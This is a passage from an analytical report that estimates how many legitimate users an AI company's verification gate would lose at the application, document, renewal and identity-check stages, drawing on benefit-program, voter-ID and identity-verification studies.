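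An AI error message gets the user's attention by interrupting her work, but she may put off the form to finish her task and then forget it. People who are blocked often will get many reminders. In California, 41% of people responded to the first tax notice and 22% of the second trial's sample responded to another notice, which together imply that about 54% responded after two. An estimate based on a user's first block will therefore overstate the eventual loss among people who do security work every week.

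Evidence is mixed on whether people fail to apply because the benefit is small. According to IZA World of Labor's *How to improve participation in social assistance programs*, British figures show that people entitled to larger benefits are more likely to claim them. A quarter of the Californians who filed no return stood to receive $300 or less, which might not have covered a tax preparer's fee, but the rest could have received more. In Bhargava and Manoli's trial, the people who did not respond were owed more on average than those who did ($788 compared with $511), so small sums do not explain why they didn't respond.

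The value of applying at an AI gate is the difference between what the gated model can do and what the user can get without it. A penetration tester who needs working exploits therefore has more to gain than someone for whom an older model's answer is good enough.

The trials are better at showing which messages work than at ruling out reasons people don't apply. Bhargava and Manoli told half their sample that honest mistakes would bring no penalty, and claims did not rise. But survey respondents put the chance of an audit at 23% on average, when it was about 2%. The message may not have changed that belief, so fear of an audit could still have kept people from claiming. The same caution applies to the messages about time and stigma. The evidence is strongest that confusing forms and doubts about eligibility reduce applications, because changing the form altered both beliefs and behaviour.

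### A range for the application stage

The figures below show the share of eligible people who did not apply or claim. The projection comes from Bhargava and Manoli, who estimated the response if the IRS sent its most effective notice first and then repeated it.

| Situation | Share who did not apply or claim |
|---|---|
| US taxpayers already filing a return | 10% |
| Uruguay's emergency plan and Bolivia's pension | About 20% |
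| US taxpayers who missed the credit, after two of the best notices (projection) | 25% |
| Mexico's cash programme | About 40% |
| California food stamp recipients eligible for the state tax credit | 50% |
| US taxpayers who missed the credit, after one ordinary notice, 2006–2009 | 48–59% |

When an AI gate's error message links straight to a short form, a defensible estimate is that 20% to 60% of legitimate users will not apply, with 40% as a working middle value. That means 4,000 to 8,000 of every 10,000 legitimate users would apply.

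The lower limit is above the 10% for taxpayers because AI users have to open a separate form and usually have nobody to fill it in for them. The upper limit matches the weakest response to an ordinary tax notice. Those taxpayers had already missed the credit once, whereas some blocked AI users are keen enough to apply the same day, so if the gate has a clear link and a short form, fewer than 60% of users should usually fail to apply. The middle value is a judgement, since none of these studies measured an AI gate.

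Several conditions move a gate within the range:

| Towards 20% | Towards 60% |
|---|---|
| The message names the programme and says who can qualify | The message only says that the request may break the rules |
| The form is short and asks only what the company needs | The form is dense or asks questions that screen nobody out |
| The company fills in details it already holds | The user must gather and enter everything |
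| The user meets the block every week | The user meets it once |
| No other model does the task well | An older model gives an adequate answer |

The trials most directly support the conditions about the message and the form. The effects of repeated blocks and of substitutes are inferred from evidence on reminders and benefit size. The loss could fall outside the range, exceeding 60%, if the refusal does not mention the programme or if applying takes weeks of preparation.

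Tiers that accept only organisations need a separate calculation, because one person's decision affects many users. Suppose 1,000 legitimate testers work at 20 companies, and administrators at 12 of them apply. If each company has 50 testers, 40% of the testers are lost at this stage. If one of the eight companies that did not apply has 500 of the 1,000 testers, more than half are lost. The analyst should therefore estimate the share of testers whose employers will apply, since the share of employers that apply can be very different.

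## Estimate how many will fail to supply documents or renew

A person who is willing to apply may still not supply the evidence a company asks for, because she doesn't have it or sends only part of it. If she gains access, the company may ask for proof again later. First-time proof and each renewal need separate estimates, because people fail them for different reasons and often regain access after a missed renewal. The documents stage ends when the user has sent everything requested, so if an identity check then rejects her genuine passport, that loss belongs to the identity stage.

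### Proof at the start: the school-meals pilot

The most useful evidence on asking first-time applicants for proof comes from free and reduced-price school lunches for children from low-income families in the United States. Normally a parent states the family's income on a form without sending proof, and the school district later checks a small sample of forms. The US Department of Agriculture suspected that many approved children did not qualify, so in 2000 it invited districts to try stricter procedures.

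*Evaluation of the National School Lunch Program Application/Verification Pilot Projects* (Burghardt, Gleason and colleagues, 2004) compared 12 of the districts that volunteered with 12 similar districts that kept the usual rules. The researchers interviewed roughly 3,000 households about their income to work out which children qualified without relying on the districts' decisions.

Nine of the 12 pilot districts required every applicant to send proof of income or public assistance with the form. The table shows the share of children approved in those districts and their comparison districts, adjusted for differences between households. It excludes children approved from welfare records without an application.

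| Children | Usual rules | Proof required | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified for free or reduced-price meals | 51.1% | 42.0% | −9.1 |
| Qualified for free meals | 62.4% | 53.1% | −9.3 |
| Did not qualify for either | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0.0 |
| Did not qualify for free meals but got them | 4.1% | 3.3% | −0.8 |

The first two differences are statistically significant and the last two are not. For all children who qualified, the relative loss is:

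(51.1 − 42.0) ÷ 51.1 = 18%

When districts asked for proof, about 18 of every 100 eligible children who would have got cheaper meals under the usual rules missed out, so the pass rate for this stage is 82%. An estimate for an AI gate should use this 18% rather than the drop of 9 percentage points among all eligible children, because about half of those children had no approval under the usual rules either, and the application stage already accounts for people like them.

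The 18% covers several kinds of failure. Burghardt and colleagues point out that some parents may not have wanted to show documents to the school district, while others may have lacked them or sent an incomplete set. Districts handling more paperwork may also have made more mistakes. Some of these parents would never have submitted a form. An analyst who has already raised the estimate of non-applicants to account for a gate's document requirement should not subtract the same people again here.

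The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 16 percentage points, or a relative loss of 4% to 32%. The relative loss falls to 13% if we include the children whom districts approved from welfare records without requiring them to send anything.

The pilot districts volunteered for the stricter checks rather than being assigned at random. The researchers matched each one to a similar district in the same state, but districts that volunteer may differ in ways that no data set records. The nine districts were also better off than most. About 9% of their school-age children lived in poverty, compared with 15% in the typical district, and none of the nine was in the central city of a metropolitan area. Families elsewhere may have found the documents harder to produce.

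The other three pilot districts were poorer and tested a different procedure. They approved families without proof, checked a sample, and checked many more if at least a quarter of the sample had their benefits reduced or ended. Among children who qualified for free meals, 64% were approved for free or reduced-price meals in these districts, compared with 80% in the comparison districts, a relative loss of 20%. Three districts are weak evidence on their own, but the result is close to the 18% loss in the other nine.

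Requiring proof may deter some people who don't qualify, even though the pilot didn't detect this. So few ineligible children were approved to begin with that the study could reliably detect only a fall of about half, from 4% to 2%. But there is reason to expect a weak effect, because a parent who hides one source of income can still send genuine proof of another.

In the first year of the pilot, officials had only administrative counts, which showed that the number of children approved for free meals had fallen by 20% in the districts requiring proof. The counts couldn't show whether the rule was catching families who had understated their income or turning away children who qualified. Interviews later found a significant fall only among children who qualified. An AI company that starts asking for documents and sees approvals drop by a fifth can't tell from that figure whether it has stopped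 attackers or lost legitimate users.

### Why a missing reply is weak evidence

In *Case Study of National School Lunch Program Verification Outcomes*, Burghardt, Silva and Hulsey (2004) tested an assumption companies may be tempted to make, that people who don't answer a request for proof had something to hide. They studied 21 large urban and suburban school districts that had already approved families for benefits and then asked a sample of them for proof. Half the sampled households did not reply by the deadline, so the districts had to end their benefits.

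Interviewers then visited 632 of the households that had not replied. Just over half qualified for at least the benefit they had lost, so roughly a quarter of all the households asked for proof lost a benefit they were entitled to. About a quarter of the non-responders had regained approval by 1 March, roughly two and a half months after the deadline.

The researchers also interviewed 532 households that had sent proof and kept the same benefit. In districts that chose households at random, 30% of these did not qualify for their benefit at the time of the interview, compared with 44% of the households that had not replied. Households that had not replied were therefore only moderately more likely to be ineligible. Some incomes had changed in the two or three months between the check and the interview, which affects both percentages. The 21 districts were not a random sample of the country,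 so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

At an AI gate, a missing document is likely to be even weaker evidence, because attackers probably make up a much smaller share of applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 100 are attackers. If 60% of the attackers and 20% of the legitimate users fail to send documents, the company turns away 60 attackers and 1,980 legitimate users. About 97% of the people turned away are legitimate, even though attackers were three times as likely not to send documents.

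### Kansas: people who had already applied

From January 2013, Kansas required people registering to vote there for the first time to prove US citizenship, for example with a birth certificate or passport. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas struck the rule down after a trial in *Fish v. Kobach* (2018), and the Tenth Circuit upheld that decision in *Fish v. Schwab* (2020). The trial findings are useful for this stage because everyone in the main count had already applied.

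By 28 March 2016, Kansas had stopped 31,089 applications because the applicants had not supplied proof, suspending 14,770 and cancelling 16,319. Michael McDonald, a political scientist who testified against the rule, used a file from three days later that listed 30,732, which he calculated was about 12% of all applications since the rule began. State officials had told counties to contact each suspended applicant at least three times, so many of these people had failed to send proof despite reminders.

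The court also counted noncitizens. Giving the state's evidence full credit, it found that 39 had managed to register, in records covering about 19 years from 1999. It is tempting to divide 31,089 by 39 and say that the rule blocked about 800 people for every noncitizen it was meant to stop, but the two counts measure different things:

- The 31,089 applications came from a little over three years under the rule. Most of the 39 noncitizens registered before it existed.
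- The 39 got onto the rolls, so they are not people whom the rule stopped. The court found 28 noncitizens whom it did stop, equal to 0.09% of the suspended and cancelled applications.
- The 39 and the 28 are only the cases that officials found, for instance at naturalisation ceremonies or by comparing voter lists with driving-licence records. There could have been others.
- Not all 31,089 applicants were proven citizens. McDonald thought that most were, and the court agreed that the rule had blocked tens of thousands of eligible people. Some suspended applicants could still have completed their registration later.

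Neither count includes citizens or noncitizens who never applied because of the rule. The evidence still supports the conclusion that the rule blocked far more citizens than known noncitizens, but it doesn't support a precise ratio.

The trial evidence also shows why people who have a document may not send it. An expert for the state surveyed people on the suspended list and estimated that only about 2% lacked access to proof. The court objected that he had counted people as having access when someone else kept their document. Steven Fish, one of the plaintiffs, could not find his birth certificate and did not know how to replace it, because the air force base where he was born had closed. His sister found it in a safe nearly two years after he applied.

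Volunteers from the Kansas League of Women Voters took a portable copier to the homes of 115 people on the suspended list, and only 30 of them eventually registered. At least half of those 30 could not produce the document during the visit. An AI company that surveys users on whether they have a company registration or a testing certificate will therefore overestimate how many will upload one.

The court gave little weight to Kansas officials' argument that the burden must be small because registration and turnout had risen between 2010 and 2014. The 2014 elections were much more competitive, and most voters had registered before the rule began, so it did not apply to them. Likewise, rising use of an AI capability would be poor evidence that a new document check imposes no burden if most users had joined before the check and never had to pass it.

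### Arkansas: proof every month

Arkansas tested a heavier demand on people with Medicaid health insurance for nine months from June 2018, until a court stopped it (Brookings, 2026). KFF's *Disability and Technical Issues Were Key Barriers* explains that adults aged 30 to 49 had to complete 80 hours of work or other approved activities each month, and report those hours monthly, unless they were exempt. They lost coverage if they failed to comply in any three months of a calendar year, so someone who worked full time but did not report it could still lose coverage.

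More than 18,000 people lost their insurance in 2018. *Red tape leads to coverage losses, hurts workers*, by the NC Justice Center, an advocacy group, puts this at nearly 25% of the people subject to the rule. It also cites studies suggesting that only 6% would not have met the rule's terms. Even if all of that 6% lost coverage, another 19% lost it despite working enough or qualifying for an exemption. That is 19 out of 94, or about 20% of the people who met the terms.

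This figure is rough because the 6% comes from separate research, not from checking the people who lost coverage. But Brookings also concludes that most people lost coverage because of difficulty reporting, not because they had failed to do the required activities. A 2019 analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, quoted by News From The States, found that more than 95% of the people targeted already complied or should have been exempt, and found no significant change in employment.

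Arkansas is implementing a newer federal work-reporting rule, and state officials expect as many as 42,000 people to lose coverage, according to News From The States. That figure is a forecast, so it can't serve as a base rate. Even an actual count would not show how many of those people met the rule's requirements. Georgetown CCF's *Tracking Arkansas Implementation of HR 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* argues that states need to publish the reasons for disenrolment and how many people lose coverage for procedural reasons.

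A procedural disenrolment means someone lost coverage because their paperwork was incomplete, not because the state had found them ineligible. Many people lost Medicaid this way after states resumed regular renewals in 2023, following a pause during the pandemic. Some of them no longer qualified and did not bother to reply, so the procedural share of disenrolments differs from the share of people wrongly cut off, though the two are often treated as the same.

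An analyst needs to know how many people renewed and how many of the procedural cases still qualified to convert a procedural share into a loss rate. In an invented example, 100 people come up for renewal, 70 keep their coverage, 10 prove ineligible and 20 lose coverage for procedural reasons. The procedural share is 20 of 30 disenrolments, or 67%. If half of those 20 people still qualified, as in the school-meals case study, 10 of the 80 eligible people lost coverage, so the loss rate is only 12.5%.

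### Renewals: the food-stamp interview dates

Homonoff and Somerville (2020), in *Program Recertification Costs*, examined 39,702 food-stamp renewals in San Francisco between 2014 and 2016. To keep their benefits, households had to submit a form, send proof of income and complete an interview by the last day of the month. Only 48% succeeded, even though they already knew about the benefit and had qualified for it before.

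Some of the others no longer qualified. Homonoff and Somerville used the county's interview schedule to isolate the effect of the procedure. Staff spread the first appointments through the month in effectively random order. A household that missed a call at the start of the month had about four weeks to rebook, while one that missed a call near the end had only a few days.

Households with the latest interview dates were 11 percentage points (22%) less likely to renew than those with the earliest. Ineligibility can't explain the difference, because an interview date has nothing to do with whether a household is poor enough to qualify. People with late dates were just as likely to complete the first interview they attempted, but less likely to complete any interview at all. This suggests that many people overlooked the first appointment and that those with early dates had time to complete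 another.

About 46% of the households that failed to renew were receiving food stamps again within 90 days, most of them within a month. In the quarter when their renewal was due, 96% of these households had wages below the income limit, compared with 97% of households that renewed on time. The wage records leave out other kinds of income, but they suggest that most of the returning households had qualified all along.

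Of every 100 households in these figures, 48 renewed and about 24 failed to renew but returned within 90 days. If we assume those 72 still qualified and the other 28 did not, 24 of the 72, or about 33%, lost their benefits at the deadline while still entitled to them. The true figure would be higher if some of the 28 still qualified, and lower if some of the 24 had briefly earned too much to qualify.

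The lasting loss is smaller. About a quarter of the households that failed to renew only because of a late interview date stayed off food stamps for at least a year. In the published version of the study, Homonoff and Somerville (2021) found that households cut off because of late dates were as needy as the average participant.

Some people miss a renewal because the request never reaches them. *SNAP Experiences Summary* (2025) describes a study in which about one in five households that left food stamps and later returned had changed address, so they may not have received the notice. An AI company would have the same problem if it sent a renewal email to an administrator who had changed jobs.

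### Ranges for first-time proof and renewal

The table gathers the evidence on how many qualified people failed to supply proof.

| Demand | Estimated loss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| School meals, proof with the form | 18% (4–32%) | Nine volunteer districts, not randomised |
| School meals, checks after approval | 20% | Three districts |
| Kansas, proof of citizenship | About 12% of applications | Not all applicants were proven citizens |
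| Arkansas, monthly reports | About 20% or more | Compares figures from separate sources |
| San Francisco, yearly renewal | About 33% at the deadline | Assumes who still qualified |

For first-time proof, a defensible estimate is that 10% to 30% of legitimate users who would otherwise apply will not supply the documents, with 20% as a working middle value. The lower limit is slightly below the Kansas figure, and the upper limit is close to the top of the confidence interval from the school-meals pilot. If 6,000 of 10,000 legitimate users would apply and 20% of those did not supply documents, about 4,800 would complete both steps.

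This range assumes that users could obtain the documents with some effort. If a gate requires something that some legitimate users can't get, the analyst should count those users separately. Suppose the gate requires two certified testers, and 15% of the testers who would apply work in one-person firms, so none of them can pass. If 20% of the remaining 85% don't send their evidence, only 68% get past this stage, a loss of 32%.

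When a renewal requires people to act by a deadline, a reasonable estimate is that 10% to 35% will lose access at first, with a middle value of 20%. The lower limit is close to the 11-point effect of a late interview date alone, and the upper limit is slightly above the rough San Francisco estimate. If a quarter of those who lose access never return, as with the late interview dates, each renewal permanently excludes about 3% to 9% of users, with a middle value of 5%. Losses from a one-click renewal could fall below both ranges.

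Both ranges come from people dealing with government offices, so they need adjusting for AI users. Whether to use the temporary or the lasting figures depends on what the estimate is for. Suppose 1,000 people must renew once a year and 200 miss the deadline. If 150 return after a month and 50 stay away all year, 20% have no access the day after the deadline and 5% have none at the end of the year. Over the whole year, the group loses 750 of its 12,000 person-months of access, or about 6%.

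Losses from renewals also accumulate. If each renewal permanently removes 5% of the remaining users, three annual renewals would remove 14%. Applying the same rate to 12 monthly renewals gives 46%, which is probably too high. People who get through the first few are likely to be better organised or more motivated than those who dropped out, so later renewals should remove a smaller share.

### Applying the renewal range to keys and repeat checks

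Software can make the weekly key replacements under Anthropic's Defense Access without anyone having to remember, so a team that automates the job faces one set-up task, which the analyst should count as part of first-time proof. Counting each replacement as a renewal with a 5% lasting loss would leave only 7% of users after a year, which is not credible. For teams that replace keys by hand, the renewal range applies only if a missed week ends their access, and the company's own logs would give a better estimate than any benefit study.

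The change to Anthropic's key rules on 15 December 2026 is closer to a real renewal, because teams must update their scripts by a fixed date. If 1,000 approved users depend on scripts that use the old keys, the range implies that 100 to 350 would lose access at first and roughly 25 to 90 would still lack it a year later. The losses could be much more uneven than this, because one engineer often maintains the scripts for a whole team, and everyone on the team loses access if that engineer misses the notice.

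Individual users who have to reverify with OpenAI, including those affected by its verification error, face a harder renewal because they must repeat the identity check. The renewal range covers only whether people complete the steps, not whether they pass the check. If 1,000 users need to reverify, 800 complete the steps in time and 95% of those pass the identity check, then 760 regain access by the deadline and 240 do not.

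Most users will not need to reverify in a given year, so the estimate should apply the failure rate only to those who do. If 10% of approved users lose a key during the year and 20% of those don't complete the repeat check in time, 2% of all approved users temporarily lose access. If a company made everyone reverify once a year, the same failure rate would mean that 20% temporarily lose access.

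## Estimate how many the identity check will reject or put off

A user who has sent evidence about her work may still have to prove who she is, usually by photographing a government ID and taking a selfie. She may not complete this step because she has no ID the company accepts, the check rejects her genuine ID (a false rejection), or she doesn't want to show it. These losses need separate estimates because a change that reduces one may not reduce the others. For example, clearer camera instructions may help someone whose passport photo came out blurred, but not someone who has no passport or won't upload one.

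Some of these people may already be counted in the documents estimate, because the 18% loss from the school-meals pilot includes both people who lacked the documents and people who refused to show them. To avoid counting them twice, the analyst should use the documents range only for evidence about a user's work and estimate photo ID separately. If a gate requires only photo ID, the documents range doesn't apply.

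### How a remote check rejects real people

GAO's *Identity Verification* (2024), an audit of the US government's sign-in service Login.gov, divides a remote check into three tasks. The checker works out which person the applicant claims to be, confirms that the evidence is genuine, and confirms that the applicant is that person. For the user, this usually means four steps:

1. **Document photo.** She photographs her ID, and software reads it and looks for signs of tampering.
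2. **Selfie.** She photographs her own face.
3. **Liveness.** Software looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera, not a printed photo or a video.
4. **Match.** Software compares the selfie with the photo on the ID.

Small failure rates at each step of the identity check add up, as they do across the stages of a whole gate. Suppose 98% of genuine users take usable photos, and the document check, liveness check and face match then pass 95%, 97% and 99% of the users who reach them. Multiplying the four rates gives 89%, so the identity check rejects about 11% of genuine users.

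The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Login.gov, recruited volunteers in 2023 and 2024 to measure how often commercial products make this mistake. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results for the 3,991 people who finished. Each photographed an ID and took a selfie for five products in random order. They worked alone on their own phones, not in a laboratory, according to GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*, so the results reflect ordinary problems such as poor light. The researchers gave the products code names.

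| Product | Share of genuine users it rejected | Groups with unusual rates |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Fewer rejections of Asian American and Pacific Islander users |
| Dingo | 15.8% | More rejections of Black users and users with darker skin |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None |

The study could have missed sizeable differences between groups. Fatima and colleagues treated a group's gap from the average as more than chance only if it reached a threshold, which ranged from 4.5 to 8.2 percentage points depending on the product. For the 576 participants with the darkest skin tones, three products besides Dingo came close to their thresholds.

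The averages could also be too low for a real gate because they leave out volunteers who abandoned the study, and those volunteers may have been less comfortable with the technology. GSA also aimed for equal representation of five racial and ethnic groups, so the averages don't describe the American population, let alone the customers of an AI company.

### What retries would change

Fatima and colleagues describe no rule for retries. They didn't tell participants whether they had passed, so nobody could retry in response to a rejection. Their rates are therefore closest to what a gate would produce on a user's first attempt.

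How much a second attempt helps depends on why the first one failed. Someone who photographed her licence under a bright lamp will probably pass next time, but someone with a badly scratched licence may fail every time. If a is the share of users who would always fail, and r is the chance that anyone else fails a single attempt, then:

loss after k attempts = a + (1 − a) × rᵏ

Suppose a product rejects 15% of genuine users on the first attempt. If every failure is bad luck, only 2.3% of users will fail twice in a row, but if every failure has a lasting cause, 15% will still be rejected however often they try. If 5% of users always fail and the rest have a 10.5% chance of failing each attempt, 15% are rejected after one attempt, 6% after two and 5% after three.

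This assumes that everyone tries again. If three in ten rejected users give up after the first failure, the loss after two attempts is about 9%, not 6%. An estimate should use the share of rejected users who retry, which a company can find in its logs.

The share of people who always fail is the hardest part to estimate. Every participant in the GSA study tried all five products, so it would help to know how many were rejected by several of them, but the published averages are for each product separately.

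Some blind people are likely to fail the check repeatedly. Oommen and Sharma (2026) analysed 219 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 blind or low-vision people about proving their identity to government services in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*. Selfies, document photos and liveness checks are designed for users who can see what the camera sees. Trying again with the same screen does little to help a user who can't tell whether her licence is in the frame. Some people ask a relative or helper to complete the check, which means sharing sensitive information with them.

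Oommen and Sharma chose posts and participants to learn about these problems, so their work can't supply a failure rate. It does show that a gate can have a low average rejection rate and still block nearly everyone in a small group. If the gate offers no other route, an analyst should separately count the users who need one.

### Why suppliers' figures can look much better

Suppliers can quote much lower error rates than these because their figures may cover only one step of the check. New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, for example, reports in its *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* that its system rejected 0.7% of genuine users at the face match and none at the liveness check. Only 148 volunteers took part, so 0.7% is about one person.

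The US Department of Homeland Security has also tested the steps separately. It tested the face match with 1,632 volunteers and three phone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of the 16 systems met all the department's minimum standards, but three wrongly rejected more than half of genuine matches. Some systems failed before comparing any faces because they couldn't properly extract the photo from the ID.

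Document checks did worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes a test of seven systems, four of which rejected too many genuine documents to meet the minimum standard. False rejection rates ranged from 0.6% to over 97%. The system with the 0.6% rate also accepted 13.8% of fraudulent documents, so a low false rejection rate can mean a check is lax. The system that rejected over 97% of genuine documents still accepted more than 10% of fraudulent ones.

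The test covered genuine IDs from only Maryland and California, and an AI company with customers in many countries has to recognise far more kinds of document. The GSA study is the better starting point for an estimate because its participants went through the whole process on their own phones. A company that has already chosen a product should ask the supplier what share of genuine users pass every step, counting failed photo captures as failures.

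### GOV.UK Verify: when the check relies on records

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019) examined GOV.UK Verify, a British sign-in service for government websites. It found that 48% of people who tried to sign up succeeded in a single attempt, compared with the 90% that officials had projected in 2015.

Verify did more than compare a face with a card. Users chose a commercial company, such as Experian or the Post Office, which checked their details against passport and driving-licence data and its own records, including credit histories. A legitimate user with a genuine passport could therefore fail because the company had too little other information about them. Not all of the 52% who didn't succeed were false rejections in the sense of the GSA study.

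The 48% also leaves out people who gave up before choosing a company, for instance because they didn't have the right documents to hand. Some people who failed once may have succeeded later, which would raise the eventual pass rate.

Results were worse for some services. In 2018, 38% of people trying to reach the driver licensing agency through Verify created an account. Of those, 8.3% gave details that didn't match the agency's records, so only about 35% of the people who tried could use the service.

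The figure for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people, is harder to interpret. The National Audit Office writes that 38% of claimants could verify their identity online, "of the 70% of claimants that attempt to sign up". If 38% is a share of all claimants, 54% of those who tried succeeded. If it is a share of those who tried, only 27% of all claimants succeeded. An analyst who uses the figure needs to say which reading she chose.

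Under either reading, the remaining claimants did not necessarily lose their benefits, because staff verified people manually, at an expected cost of about £40 million over ten years. An AI gate that relies on similar records but has no manual route would lose the users it could not verify.

### When a biometric check becomes compulsory

Two trials in India show how much the effect of an identity check depends on how officials introduce it. In the state of Jharkhand, where households collect subsidised food from local shops, the government began requiring a household member to prove their identity with a fingerprint. The shop's device compared the fingerprint with Aadhaar, the national identity database, so the household first had to link an Aadhaar number to its ration account.

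In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied an identity check introduced in random order across 132 sub-districts. The check raised the cost of collecting rations by 17%. The share of people who received nothing rose by 2.4 percentage points, although the evidence for this increase is weaker than the usual standard (p < 0.1 rather than p < 0.05).

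The loss fell mainly on the 23% of households that had not yet linked an Aadhaar number. If it fell entirely on them, roughly 10% of those households received nothing because of the new rule (2.4 ÷ 23). The average for the whole population therefore understates the harm to this group. Likewise, an AI company that requires ID could see a small fall in total use while a large share of the people without an accepted document lose access.

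The government later began reducing shops' new deliveries by the amount of grain that electronic records showed they should still have in stock. Corruption fell after this reconciliation, but people also received less food. That loss doesn't belong in an estimate for an identity check, because people could pass the fingerprint test and still find that the shop had too little grain. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms as a whole, so that total doesn't isolate fingerprint failures either.

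The same economists found better results in Andhra Pradesh, where the state introduced biometric smartcards to pay pensions and the wages of workers on a public employment scheme. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) randomised the order in which 157 sub-districts, with 19 million people, adopted the cards. Workers spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment, and the share of households working on the scheme rose by 7.1 percentage points. Pension enrolment didn't change.

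The state introduced the cards gradually. After two years, about half of payments in the treated areas used the new system, and staff could override the biometric check. People without a working card could still receive their money, so we can learn little from the trial about the effects of making the check compulsory for everyone from the first day.

The cards also came with a more convenient payment system, in which banks' local staff paid people in their own villages. A comparison within the trial suggests that this made payments faster, and workers without cards in the same villages benefited just as much. The biometric check seems to have helped mainly by stopping officials from stealing wages. A legitimate AI user gets no similar benefit from uploading a passport, so the rise in participation in Andhra Pradesh isn't a reason to expect a verification gate to attract users.

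In the 2025 paper, Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the harm in Jharkhand mainly to how the government chose to manage the transition, so 2.4 points is a poor general estimate. The loss could be close to zero if unlinked users can still get access another way, or much larger if many more of them have to enrol before a deadline.

### Why voter-identification laws may have cost so little

Some identity requirements appear to turn away very few people. In *Strict ID Laws Don't Stop Voters*, Cantoni and Pons (2021) compared changes in registration and turnout in American states that introduced strict identification laws between 2008 and 2018 with changes in other states. They found no negative effect overall or for any group defined by race, gender, age or party. They also found no sign that campaigns against the laws had offset a loss by mobilising other voters.

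This is good evidence against assuming that every ID rule causes a large loss. But Cantoni and Pons measured turnout among everyone, and most American adults already have a suitable ID. Suppose 3% of potential voters lack one, half of them would otherwise have voted, and a third of that half get an ID in time. Turnout then falls by only one percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from other changes between elections, even though two-thirds of the would-be voters without ID have lost their vote.

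Showing ID at a polling station is also simpler than verifying identity for an AI service. An official looks at the card and hands it back, so the voter doesn't have to photograph it, pass a liveness check or trust a company with a copy. Voters usually have months to prepare for an election, whereas an AI user may need an answer the same afternoon.

The number of people turned away also depends on which documents the gate accepts. People often carry a driving licence, but many have to search for a birth certificate, as the Kansas applicants did. A gate that accepts any common photo ID should lose fewer people for lack of a document than one that accepts only passports. The voter laws are little help in estimating how many people will refuse to upload an ID they have.

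### People who won't show their ID

The closest evidence on users refusing an identity check comes from American laws that require pornography websites to verify visitors' ages. Some sites complied and others ignored the laws, so researchers could see where visitors went.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 adult internet users. They compared people in states where the best-known site, Pornhub, had restricted access with people in states where it hadn't yet done so. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 largest pornography sites:

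- 50 hours had been on sites that ignored the laws, where nothing changed.
- 30 hours continued on complying sites, mostly through VPNs, which hide a user's location.
- 10 hours moved from complying sites to sites that ignored the laws.
- 10 hours stopped.

Pornhub blocked access in nearly every state with an age-check law instead of offering the check, so most of its visitors there had no chance to accept or refuse it. Brown and colleagues also counted hours, not people, so heavy users count for much more than occasional ones. Their result therefore doesn't show that half of users refused to show ID.

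Their results are more useful for showing what people do when they meet a barrier. Of the 50 hours on complying sites, only about 10 disappeared from the market. An AI user can't avoid an account-level identity check by hiding her location, but she may be able to switch to another model. The company's own records would show that she left, but not whether she found a substitute.

Louisiana comes closer to a test of refusal because Pornhub did offer age verification there. EFF, a digital rights group, quotes the site's owner, Aylo, as saying that traffic from the state fell by approximately 80%. Aylo opposed the way these laws worked and had a reason to stress the damage. The fall would also include minors whom the law was meant to exclude, people without ID, and adults whose VPNs placed them elsewhere. The share of adults who could have verified but refused must therefore be lower than 80%,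 by an unknown amount.

Search data show a similar pattern. *Age verification and public adaptation* found that three months after the laws passed, searches for the main complying site had fallen by 51%, while searches for a non-complying site had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. Each percentage is measured from a different baseline, so we can't add them up to work out where people went. VPN use also distorts them, because Google assigns searches to a state by the user's apparent location.

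People may be especially reluctant to link their name to pornography, and free alternatives are easy to find. A security engineer who uses a company account has less reason to hide their identity and benefits more from the gated capability, but some security researchers publish under a pseudonym and may object to giving an AI company their passport. Universal Credit is a second comparison, where 30% of claimants didn't attempt Verify. Some of them lacked documents or preferred to deal with staff in person, so fewer than 30% were simply unwilling.

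### A range for each loss

These ranges are for a gate that asks for a common photo ID and a selfie. Each percentage applies to the legitimate users who remain after the losses listed above it.

| Loss | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no accepted document | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Is unwilling to show identity | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Fails the check despite a genuine document | 2% | 6% | 16% |
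| All three combined | 9% | 24% | 47% |

The range for missing documents has the weakest evidence. The low figure is the Kansas expert's 2%, which concerned proof of citizenship, not photo ID. The high figure is slightly above the 8.3% of verified users whose details didn't match the British driver agency's records, a related but different problem. The rate for paying professional users is likely to be in the lower half of the range. The range doesn't cover gates that exclude a whole country or a common type of ID.

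The high figure for unwillingness matches the share of Universal Credit claimants who didn't try Verify. The low figure is a judgement that professionals who have already sent evidence about their work will seldom refuse to show a passport. If the application page mentions the ID requirement, some unwilling users will already have left at that stage, so the low figure is the safer estimate. A gate for general consumers could put off more than 30% of users, particularly if they want to use the model for something private and have an easy substitute.

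The false rejection range allows for retries. Its middle figure is the rate after two attempts in the mixed example above, and its high figure is the first-attempt rate of the weakest of the four similar products in the GSA study. Anthropic's gate should be nearer the low end than OpenAI's, because Anthropic's users have more chances to retry or appeal. If users get only one attempt, 10% to 16% is the better range. A product as poor as Hedgehog would have a rate far above both ranges, so a company needs to test its own supplier's product before relying on either range.

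By the earlier middle estimates, 4,800 of 10,000 legitimate users apply and send evidence about their work. Of these, 240 have no accepted ID, 684 have one but are unwilling to show it, and the check falsely rejects 233 of the others. That leaves 3,643 with a confirmed identity.

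## Adjust the estimates from benefit claimants to AI users

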